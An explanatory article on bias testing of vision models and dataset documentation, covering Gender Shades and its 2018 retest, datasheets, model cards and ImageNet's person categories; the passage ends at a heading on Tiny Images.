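# Testing image models for stereotypes before release and documenting their training data

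## What bias tests and dataset documentation are for

Vision models are AI systems that classify, represent or generate images. They learn from large collections of pictures, often taken from the web, and can pick up the stereotypes in them. The researchers Ryan Steed, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Aylin Caliskan, of George Washington University, found human-like social biases in two such models. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021), they urged fellow researchers to test vision models more before deploying them, and they hoped the field would find more responsible ways to compile training datasets and document their contents. They also wanted companies to open their models to academic study.

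Steed and Caliskan's research paper, *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020), asks more narrowly for careful research and analysis before models of this kind make consequential decisions about people. Their later Brookings commentary, *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*, also calls for technical standards, impact assessments and third-party audits. An audit is a systematic examination of a model or dataset, by its maker or by outsiders.

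### Vision models and their training data

Some vision models label photographs with words such as "dog", "street" or "woman", which photo software uses for search. Others turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in one model that Steed and Caliskan studied), so that similar pictures get similar lists. Two photographs of orchids should have more similar embeddings than a photograph of an orchid and one of a centipede. People seldom see these embeddings, but developers build on them. They take a model that already produces good embeddings and train it further on their own examples, say to recognise faces or write captions, because this costs less than training a new model from scratch. A flaw in the original model can therefore end up in many products.

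The remaining kind, the text-to-image model, produces a picture from a prompt, a written request such as "a photo of a doctor". That prompt doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, so the model has to fill them in. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a central network forms the image in a compressed format, and a decoder expands it into a full picture. Skew can enter at any of these parts. If the encoder places "doctor" close to "man", the central network starts from a skewed embedding, and if the compressed format loses detail in darker skin, the decoder cannot restore it.

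All three kinds learn from a training dataset, a collection of images that often come with captions or labels, such as a wedding photograph captioned "bride and groom". Some models learn from the images alone. Leaving out the labels removes any insulting words among them, but it doesn't change who appears in the pictures or what they appear beside. Deborah Raji, who researches bias in face recognition, told MIT Technology Review that criticism had long centred on labels, and that the field now needed "accountability on how we curate these data sets".

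Sorting ten thousand generated faces by hand is tedious, so researchers testing at scale usually use an attribute classifier, a vision model that labels a pictured person's apparent gender, race, age or skin tone. It might return "woman, 30 to 39". The classifier makes errors of its own, and its labels describe only how a person looks. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) measures skin tone in generated pictures but declines to measure race, on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer race from appearance.

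### From collected images to public release

A company building a text-to-image model might start by gathering a billion captioned pictures from the web. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) distinguishes two problems that can arise this early. Representation bias means that the collection has too few examples of some people or places. Historical bias is harder to deal with because it remains even when the sampling is perfect. The pictures accurately reflect the world, including inequalities that the company may not want to reproduce.

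The company then prepares the data by removing duplicates, advertisements and violent or sexual images. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* warns that such filtering introduces biases of its own, so an examiner would want to see the data from before and after filtering. Training comes next, and staff can test the model from its first saved version onwards. Before release, they can run a fixed list of prompts, tally the outputs and still change the model if they dislike the result.

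The public rarely uses an image model on its own. The company may block some requests or add words to others without telling the user, so that "a doctor" sometimes becomes "a female doctor". A test of the finished product can therefore give a different result from a test of the underlying model.

| Point in the process | Dataset to examine | Model to test | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Yes, unfiltered | None yet | The company; anyone, if the source dataset is public |
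| Preparation | Yes, before and after filtering | None yet | The company |
| Training | Yes | Each saved version | The company |
| Evaluation before release | Yes | Yes | The company, and outsiders it invites, who can often only send prompts |
| Release as an online service | Only if the company publishes it | The product, through prompts | Users of the service |
| Release as a download | Only if the company publishes it | The model, including its internal numbers | Anyone with suitable hardware |

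The last two rows simplify a scale from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which lists six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Even an open release may be of little practical use to outsiders. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a dataset helps only those who can store it, and that thin documentation limits research even on a model anyone can download.

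The type of access an auditor gets matters as much as the date. With black-box access, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. Neither includes access to the training data, the documentation or the developer's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access. A company could therefore give an auditor its entire model without showing them any of the training images. When Casper and colleagues wrote, in January 2024, developers did most evaluations of unreleased systems in-house and chose what to disclose.

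### What a test may find

The obvious way to test a model that labels pictures is to count its mistakes. Suppose a program that assigns gender to faces is wrong about one woman in ten and one man in a hundred. Anyone with correctly labelled photographs can show that its error rates are unequal.

A model can make stereotyped associations without making a mistake. For example, a tester might measure whether a model's embeddings put pictures of men nearer to pictures of offices than pictures of women are, which involves no labels that could be wrong. Correct labels can also form a stereotyped pattern. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes tagging that tends to describe men by profession and women by appearance, which is a stereotype even if every tag is accurate.

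Skewed depiction includes both who appears in generated pictures and how they are shown. If a model drew equal numbers of male and female doctors but gave every man a scalpel and every woman a clipboard, counting the men and women would not reveal the bias.

Katzman and colleagues argue that these findings do not each correspond to one kind of harm. They sort the existing measurements for image tagging into five families and show, by example, how each family could be used to measure every type of harm they identify. They recommend using several measurements and stating which harm each one is meant to detect, because a reader cannot work that out from the method.

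### Harm through portrayal and harm through decisions

Researchers distinguish representational harms, which affect how people see a group and its standing in society, from allocational harms, which deprive members of a group of an opportunity or a resource, such as a job or a loan. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for African American names. The advertisements cause a representational harm by spreading a stereotype, even if no lender ever sees them. They also cause an allocational harm if a lender sees them and turns an applicant down.

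The tags an image system gives people can harm them in several ways. Katzman and colleagues describe how tagging a picture of a female doctor "nurse" stereotypes her, tagging a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" demeans the group, and failing to apply "person" to someone in a hijab erases Muslims. Tags can also "reify" social groups, which means treating categories such as gender as fixed and visible in a face. The remedies can conflict. Deleting all gender tags stops a system from imposing them, but it also removes the word "women" from a photograph of a suffragist march. A social media company might accept that loss, but the makers of a tool that describes pictures to blind users might well not.

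Test results don't show any of these harms directly. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) treats them as theoretical constructs, which researchers can measure only through something observable. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish what a language system does from its effects in the world. A bias test records what the system does, so showing harm requires further argument or further evidence about the people who see the output.

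The same gap exists between a model's embeddings and the decisions made with them. Steed and Caliskan mention HireVue, a recruitment company that used vision and language models to evaluate job candidates' video interviews. A skewed embedding is a reason to worry about such a tool, but it does not establish that the tool rejects more women. Further training, other inputs and perhaps a human recruiter also affect the decision, so finding out requires comparing the decisions for women and men.

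### The choice of reference distribution

Whether a set of pictures is skewed depends on the reference distribution, meaning the proportions against which the tester compares the outputs. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 pictures of people in a certain occupation, and 30 of them show women. If the standard is equal shares, women are underrepresented by 20 percentage points. If the standard is the actual workforce, and 20% of that workforce is women, they are overrepresented by 10 points.

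Nizam and Davis use a simple formula for the distance from a target. For each group, take the share in the pictures, *p*, subtract the target share, *q*, and square the difference; then add up the results:

error = Σ (*p* − *q*)²

For the invented occupation, this gives 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 against equal shares and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 against the workforce. Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so the second figure no longer shows that the model generated too many women relative to the workforce.

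To decide whether a model passes, a tester needs to set a limit on how far it may be from the target. Smith and colleagues found that studies that only name a target are much more common than studies that also set a limit. In this example, if the tester allows 10 points either way, the model passes when compared with the workforce but fails when compared with equal shares. If the tester allows 5, it fails both. Chance also affects the result, since another 100 pictures from the same model could easily include 25 or 35 women.

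No calculation can settle which reference distribution is right. Suresh and Guttag note that women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018 and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should reflect that. They leave the answer to the people it affects and accept that it may go against perfectly accurate data. Testers who use workforce figures must also choose between one country's and the world's, and no such figures exist for a prompt like "a smiling person". Using equal shares avoids these difficulties but ignores real proportions, and a model can meet that target while still drawing one group badly. Smith and colleagues complain that most studies adopt one standard or the other without defending it. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) lists suitable reference distributions among the problems still to solve. Nizam and Davis think people may reasonably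 disagree about the target and ask only that testers declare it in advance.

### What documentation can tell that a test cannot

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two co-workers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds pictures of women to the training data, and the problem shrinks. The other builds a program to predict which job candidates are suitable, and it marks women down. Adding more women changes nothing, because the program learned from human assessors' ratings, which were biased. A test would have shown much the same thing in both cases, that the system does worse by women. Telling the two problems apart requires knowing where the labels came from.

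Documentation can preserve that sort of fact. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form, called a datasheet, in which a dataset's makers answer set questions about its purpose, sources, sampling and labelling, and about whether the people in it consented. Prompting a model cannot reveal whether someone agreed to the use of their photograph. A datasheet can also show that a dataset is a poor fit before anyone spends money on training. *DataComp* (2023), a large collection of images with text, states in its datasheet that the first release focused on 38 tasks in classifying and retrieving images. A developer who wants to generate images can see from this that the dataset's makers were focusing on other tasks.

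Dataset documentation doesn't show how the finished model behaves. Training can exaggerate a skew in the data, and filters or words added to prompts can hide it. A datasheet also depends on its makers' knowledge and candour, and Gebru and colleagues state that it does not prove what a dataset contains.

A test gives evidence about the particular system being tested. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and says the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues are more doubtful, because there are far too many possible inputs to try and a developer who knows the test can correct the system's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Both points seem right, so a test is good evidence about the prompts it includes and weaker evidence about others.

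Some questions need both test results and information about the training data. In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 generated pictures showed women. If women made up 40% of the people in that occupation in the training dataset, the model has widened the gap it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. If they made up 30%, the model has only copied its data, and the company would do better to look at how it collected the training pictures. The test measures the share of women in the generated pictures, but the share in the training data has to come from the dataset or an accurate record of it, and an outsider who can only send prompts doesn't have either.

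## Face-analysis audits and the first documentation proposals, 2018–2019

In early 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii offered software developers online services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. None of the three companies reported results on a standard gender test in the service's documentation, and none described its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, measured the services' error rates from outside. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research, so one of the products they tested belonged to Gebru's employer.

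The audit needed photographs of people whose gender was known, with enough people in each group to calculate a meaningful error rate, and no existing collection met both requirements.

### The parliamentarians' faces

In 2015 the US government released IJB-A, a set of face images meant to be geographically diverse. When Buolamwini and Gebru labelled its 500 people by skin type, they found that 79.6% had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. With only 22 women in that group, one more mistake would raise their error rate by more than four percentage points. Adience, a set made for testing gender and age classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned.

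They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures whose names and titles are on record, and their governments post the portraits under permissive licences. All six countries ranked high for the share of women in parliament, and choosing three African and three Nordic countries gave a wide range of skin types. The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

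Gender Shades labelled faces by skin type rather than race. People who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, so a test on lighter-skinned Black faces reveals little about performance on darker ones. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time. Skin type is more directly relevant to photography, because manufacturers have tended to set cameras to expose lighter skin well.

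"Gender Shades" labelled skin type with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin and assess the risk of skin cancer. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as White, so the scale is coarse for everyone else. Three annotators, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The paper then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly because someone judging skin from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

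Buolamwini and Gebru assigned gender labels based on names, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and appearance. They used only two labels because the products returned only two, and they acknowledge that a binary label leaves out transgender people. The companies didn't explain whether their software was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex.

### Error rates by skin type and gender

They ran the portraits through the three services in April and May 2017. Microsoft and IBM were large sellers with public demonstrations of their software. They included Megvii's Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on their own populations. The set had no Asian parliament, so the audit couldn't really test that idea.

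The table gives the percentage of each group's faces that each product labelled with the wrong gender.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's product misclassified more than one in three darker-skinned women and about one in 300 lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would have misclassified about half of each group.

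Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time would have missed much of this. Almost all of Face++'s errors on darker faces were on women. It misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, its lowest error rate for any group. Its 16.5% error rate on darker faces as a whole would have suggested a problem with dark skin in general. Researchers call an analysis of combined characteristics, such as skin type and gender, intersectional.

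Overall accuracy concealed the gap because it is an average weighted by the size of each group:

overall error = Σ (group's share of the test set × group's error rate)

For Microsoft this gives 0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0, or about 6.3%. A company could truthfully advertise a product that is right 94% of the time. The average would look better still on a less balanced set. With the same four error rates and the mix of people in IJB-A, where 59.4% are lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's overall error falls to about 2.2% and IBM's from 12.1% to about 5.1%. The products would be no better for anyone. (This is only an illustration, since IJB-A's photographs are less uniform than official portraits and the error rates on them would probably differ.)

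Differences in photo quality do not easily explain the high error rates for darker-skinned women. The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with more consistent poses, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were consistent in lighting and pose and similar in resolution to the European ones. In this set, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of them and IBM's product 33.1%, while no other group's error rate exceeded 5.7%. South Africa had only 91 lighter-skinned members, so the error rates of zero for them are rough estimates.

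That check doesn't establish that skin tone caused the errors. "Gender Shades" notes that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whose faces the companies had trained on.

*Gender Shades* also called for companies to release more than a gender label. Of the three companies, only IBM provided a confidence score with each answer. Its scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, which would have given developers some hint that its answers for that group were less certain. All three companies set their own threshold for classifying a face as male or female, and customers couldn't change it.

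### The retest of August 2018

The researchers sent their results to the companies in December 2017 without telling any company who the others were, and named them all when they published in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the products again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions: IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

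The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, far more than for any other group. The gap between the groups with the lowest and highest error rates shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by doing worse on everyone else. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in every product.

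Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These error rates were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved, and the comparison can't show whether being named led the other companies to improve. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the first audit when they announced their updates, which is better evidence that it had an effect.

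The improvement may not extend to other faces, because a company could have tuned its product to the 1,270 faces in the test. The researchers hadn't given the companies the portraits, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set. The error rates also depended on which answers were counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence. The auditors counted every answer in their retest and found a rate of 16.97%.

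A better gender classifier does not imply better face recognition, which is the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs. When comparing one photograph with another, they wrongly declared a match 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the program.

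IBM and Microsoft both suggested that better training data had helped, but outsiders couldn't tell what the new data contained or how much of the improvement came from it. Collecting more varied faces could also create a problem of consent. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs that users of the sharing site Flickr had put under open licences, with no idea that the people in them would end up in a face recognition dataset.

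### From the audit to the datasheet

Gebru and colleagues circulated the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018, a month after the conference at which Buolamwini presented the audit. They used the audit's results as their first example of a biased AI system. They complained that developers were building products from components that came with no information about where they would work or fail.

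The draft modeled its remedy on the datasheets used in electronics. Even a resistor costing a few cents has one that gives its operating temperatures, tolerances and test results, because the wrong resistor can ruin a whole device. The draft also drew a lesson from cars, which, like face classifiers, could pass their tests because the tests left some people out. For decades almost all crash-test dummies in the United States had male proportions, and a female dummy became mandatory in frontal crash tests only in 2011. A study of cars built between 1998 and 2008 found that women wearing seat belts were 47% more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in similar crashes.

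The draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" proposed datasheets for commercial services and trained models as well as for datasets. A datasheet for IBM's classifier would have described its training data and tested behaviour, the information the auditors had lacked. The paper then focused on datasets, on the grounds that people use them both to train and to test models, and left the form for models to later work.

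They revised the questions over roughly two years, with help from product teams at two large American technology companies and from a group of lawyers. They moved the questions on law and ethics into the sections on collecting and using the data, because teams tended to skip these questions when they had a section to themselves. They also reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. On the lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with particular regulations and asked instead for facts that would help someone else decide.

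### The seven groups of questions

The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" arranges its questions in seven groups that follow a dataset from motivation to maintenance. Gebru and colleagues specify when to address five of the groups but not the other two.

| Group | A typical question | What the answers should expose | When to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset, and for what task? | The makers' aims and any financial interest | No set time |
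| Composition | Does it identify groups of people, and how large are they? | Missing groups, errors, private or offensive material | Read before collecting; answer afterwards |
| Collection process | Did the people in it know, and did they consent? | How the makers chose the sample, and how they treated workers and the people pictured | Read before collecting; answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Changes that make the data unsuitable for some tasks | Read before this work starts; answer afterwards |
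| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? | Foreseeable misuse and unfair treatment | No set time |
| Distribution | Under what licence will others receive it? | Legal limits on copying and use | Before sharing it, even inside the company |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors, and how will users hear of it? | Whether anyone remains responsible for it | Before sharing it |

The advice to read some questions early matters because a team that reads the question about consent before it collects photographs can still ask people for permission, while a year later it can only answer "no". The form is meant to improve the dataset as well as describe it, by prompting makers to change their plans.

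The questions most useful for finding stereotypes appear in several sections. Under composition, the makers describe any groups of people the dataset identifies, how they identified them and how many people each contains. Under collection, they say whether labels such as age came from the people themselves, from observers or from another model's guesses, and whether anyone checked the labels. For instance, a reader who remembered the 2017 error rates would doubt a training dataset's count of women if a program had guessed everyone's gender. Under uses, the makers say whether the data's contents or preparation might lead to stereotyping or to worse service for some groups, and what a user could do about it.

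Dataset makers can't always answer every question on the form. Counting the people in each group requires labels for gender or race, which makers may lack for good reasons, such as the privacy of the people pictured. Makers also can't foresee every use of their dataset. Gebru and colleagues recommend answering as many questions as possible rather than abandoning the form because some answers are missing.

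### A datasheet for a face dataset

To try out their questions, Gebru and colleagues filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs that the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. They hadn't made the dataset, and chose it largely because its makers had documented it so well, which makes it a favourable case. The example uses the questions from the 2018 draft, which differ slightly from the final ones.

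The dataset was designed to test whether a program could tell if two pictures showed the same person. It became a standard test, and in 2014 the developers of one face recognition system reported 97.35% accuracy on it. That figure might reassure a developer choosing between products.

The datasheet would make the developer more cautious. It lists two outside researchers' estimates that 77.5% of the people in the dataset were male and that 83.5% were White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. They estimated that only 1.57% were aged 20 or under. A program could therefore score very high while working badly on Black women or teenagers, and anyone planning to use it in a school would need another test.

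The dataset's makers gathered pictures from online news stories and used an automatic face detector to find the faces. The datasheet warns that this detector may have made systematic errors by race, gender or age. Any face it missed was left out of the dataset, so the detector could have skewed the collection even if the newspapers had printed pictures of everyone equally. Counting the final images wouldn't reveal whether it had. The detector also left few faces in profile, or from above or below, which matters to anyone working with ceiling cameras.

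On consent the datasheet is blunt. Nobody told the people in the photographs that their faces were going into a dataset, nobody asked for their agreement, and they had no way to withdraw. The authors concluded that the dataset did not comply with the European Union's data protection law. (This is the kind of legal judgement that their lawyers later persuaded them to stop requesting.)

Other answers would help a user much less. The datasheet lists "unknown" for who collected the data, what they earned, and over what period they collected it. It doesn't substantively answer whether the dataset puts a social group at an unfair disadvantage, although the figures a few pages earlier suggest an obvious answer. It describes the risk of harm as minimal because the pictures were already public. That seems hasty, since appearing in a newspaper once is different from having one's named face in a file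 that developers use to build recognition software.

The datasheet also repeats the weakness that the 2018 audit exposed. It gives the share of women and the share of Black people separately, but not the share of Black women. From those figures alone, Black women could make up anywhere from 0% to 8.47% of the dataset. The authors answered the question about the distribution of groups, but that question did not cover combinations of groups.

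The datasheet also gives two different totals for the number of people in the dataset, 5,749 in the text and 5,649 in a table. It lists 1,680 people with two or more pictures and 4,069 with one, which adds up to 5,749, so the table is wrong. The mistake is harmless here, but a reader could find it only because the datasheet included enough other numbers to check the total.

### Data statements, nutrition labels and model cards

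Three related proposals appeared at about the same time. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A group connected with the MIT Media Lab designed the Dataset Nutrition Label, named after the panel on packaged food. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, including Gebru and Deborah Raji, presented model cards, the documentation format for trained models that the datasheets draft had called for.

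| Form | What it describes | Main intended readers | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset of any kind | Its makers, and people deciding whether to use it | Written answers to the seven groups of questions |
| Data statement | A dataset of speech or text | Developers and users of language technology | Why the makers chose the material, which variety of language it is in, who produced it and who labelled it |
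| Dataset nutrition label | A dataset, in a standard summary | Data specialists choosing what to train on | Source and licence, a list of variables, summary statistics and charts |
| Model card | A trained model | Developers, policymakers and people the model affects | Intended uses, test data, results for separate groups and their combinations, ethical concerns |

Suppose a company trains a model on captioned photographs of weddings. A datasheet would record where the photographs came from and whether the couples had consented to their use. A data statement would record who wrote the captions and in what kind of English, which could explain why some couples' clothes are captioned "wedding dress" and others' "traditional costume". Gebru and colleagues suggest adding such questions to the datasheet when a dataset contains language.

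The nutrition label would let a data specialist compare several collections in a few minutes. It is quicker to prepare than a datasheet because software can produce some parts, such as the statistics and charts. But the first prototype described a table of payments from drug companies to doctors, and a chart of variables is more informative about a table than about a million photographs. A label for an image collection could easily give the number and size of the pictures but omit who is in them.

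A model card would come last, once the company had a model to test. It is the closest of the four to *Gender Shades* because it should give results for each group and for combinations of groups. A card for Microsoft's 2017 classifier would have had to show the 20.8% beside the 6.3%. A model card also has a section on training data, but *Model Cards for Model Reporting* accepts that developers might not be able to disclose much there and asks for at least some basic information.

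### The case against automatic datasheets

A program could fill in parts of a datasheet in seconds by counting the images, looking for duplicates and listing the file formats. It would also have avoided the error of giving the same figure as 5,649 in one place and 5,749 in another. Gebru and colleagues nevertheless say that the process of creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because they want the makers to use the process to think about what they are doing, including their assumptions and the harm the dataset might cause.

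This is a good argument for the questions about purpose, consent and misuse, which no program could answer from the image files. It is weaker for simple counts, because nobody gains much by adding up photographs by hand. The first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" suggested an interactive survey that would turn people's answers into a datasheet, so the objection was to automating the thinking behind the answers, not the work of writing them up. Machine-readable formats later took automation further.

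Writing a datasheet by hand takes work. In their first draft, Gebru and colleagues expected one to run to three to five pages, but someone has to gather the information, and the people who know it may have left. They recognised that this work might burden small organisations more than large ones. They also recognised that companies had reasons to say little, since a frank answer might lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity, or help a competitor. They replied that preparing a dataset takes far more work than describing it, and that a good datasheet saves its makers from answering the same questions repeatedly. Both points are plausible, but companies still have an incentive to leave out embarrassing details.

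Outsiders also have trouble checking the answers, though they can check some if the dataset is public. Two researchers were able to estimate the mix of people in Labeled Faces in the Wild years after its release because anyone could download the pictures, but they couldn't have learned from the pictures what the data collectors were paid. The final version of the datasheet helps a little by asking makers to reproduce the exact wording of any notice or consent request. This gives sceptical readers something to examine, but they still depend on the makers to supply the right document.

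Outsiders can check almost nothing about a private dataset. If Megvii had announced in 2018 that half the faces in its new training dataset belonged to darker-skinned people, the auditors could have measured its product's error rate again, as they did, but they couldn't have counted the faces. A low error rate would have fit the announcement but not confirmed it, because the company might have improved the product in some other way.

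## Audits of large image datasets since 2019

Outsiders can check a public dataset only if they have a way to examine millions of pictures. Someone who looked at one picture per second without stopping would need more than five months to get through ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures first presented in 2009. LAION-400M, a 2021 collection of captioned pictures, would take about thirteen years. Auditors therefore use shortcuts, often several in the same audit.

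| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the category list | Auditors read the labels, which are far fewer than the pictures | Offensive pictures under harmless labels; any dataset that has captions instead of categories |
| Searching captions | A program finds every caption containing a chosen word | Misspellings, other languages, and words nobody thought to look for |
| Running classifiers over a sample | A program scores pictures or captions for nudity, hate or apparent gender | Whatever the program fails to recognise, and rare items outside the sample |
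| Annotating people by hand | Workers record the apparent gender, skin colour or age of the people pictured | Nearly all of the dataset, because the work is slow; anything a picture can't show |
| Matching known files | Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each picture and compares it with the codes of known illegal pictures | New pictures, and known ones that someone has altered enough to change the code |

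### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet's makers set out to illustrate English nouns, which they took from WordNet, a database of word meanings that Princeton University developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms together and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. For each group, the team queried image search engines and paid online workers to click on the pictures that matched. This works well for categories like greyhounds, but WordNet's entries under "person" include insults, illnesses and religions as well as occupations, and ImageNet ended up with 2,832 categories of people. The team had dropped the entries labeled offensive or derogatory in WordNet, but some offensive entries had no such label.

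Most researchers had little reason to look at ImageNet's categories of people. In a 2019 statement, the ImageNet team noted that users had mostly worked with a subset of 1,000 categories made for a competition, and that only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

In their September 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, researcher Kate Crawford and artist Trevor Paglen described photographs in ImageNet's person categories, including a child in sunglasses under a label that included "failure" and "loser", and a woman asleep on a plane under "snob". They also trained a classifier on only the person categories and put it online as *ImageNet Roulette*, where anyone could upload a photograph and see its label. The project demonstrated what a model can learn from such data. It couldn't show how often products applied insulting labels to people, because the classifier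 could assign only person labels.

They objected more fundamentally to the assumption that a picture shows what kind of person someone is. Removing the insulting labels would not correct that assumption, because it also underlay neutral ones. For example, "assistant professor" and "associate professor" were separate categories, although a person's appearance doesn't reveal their academic rank.

ImageNet's team had started working on the categories about a year before the essay appeared. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, first had twelve graduate students mark each category as safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" covered slurs, profanities, and labels that might offend if misapplied, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated how easily they could form a mental image of each safe category, from 1 to 5. The researchers set the cutoff at an average of 4,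 which kept "skier" (4.50) and excluded "bookworm" (3.77).

| Result | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The ratings were an imperfect measure of whether a photograph can show that someone belongs to a category. "Sister" scored 4.6, perhaps because people pictured their own sisters, although a photograph can't show whether a woman has siblings. A model's accuracy would have been no better a measure. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, and it was right 89% of the time on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines had mostly returned pictures of ancient artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from pictures of people.

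Crawford and Paglen welcomed the planned removals in a statement published by The Art Newspaper (2019), but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues. The cleaned ImageNet came out in 2021 with the 158 categories. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found that it still contained 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories, because those pictures had also had other labels. Some pictures from "lover" remained under "bosom". The surviving category "rapper" contained only pictures of Black men.

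### Counting the people

To find out who appears under the acceptable labels, Yang and colleagues had online workers annotate 100 random pictures from each of 139 categories. The workers located the people in the pictures without a face detector, which avoided the kind of skew that one may have caused in Labeled Faces in the Wild. On average, only 6.2% of a category's pictures were labelled "dark" for skin colour. The share was 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player", which fits the stereotypes, and 51.9% for "first lady", where most of the pictures showed Michelle Obama.

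Annotating those 13,900 pictures took 109,545 judgements. At the same rate, LAION-400M would need more than three billion.

The researchers decided not to publish the labels of individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person pictured. They proposed a tool that would remove pictures from over-represented groups until a category reached the proportions the user chose. Because the labels are unpublished, nobody can use them to compare a model's error rates between groups, as the 2018 face-analysis audit did with pictures of parliamentarians.

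In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) used classifiers to count people in the 1,000-category subset. One program counted 132,201 people in the training pictures and another counted 97,678, of whom it labelled 73% as men. They regard guessing gender from appearance as scientifically flawed. The counts also look far too low. Luccioni and Crawford describe a later study that found 562,626 faces in the subset, using a commercial face detector and human checks. That study covered slightly more pictures, but if its count is right, both earlier programs missed most of the faces, and the 73% figure describes only the people the second program detected.

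Classifiers were more useful for narrowing down which images to check by hand. Prabhu and Birhane used a program that scores pictures for nudity to identify five categories to search, including "bikini" and "miniskirt". They and their volunteers looked through pictures in those categories and confirmed about 60 that were pornographic or taken without the woman's consent, some of them up women's skirts.

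### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

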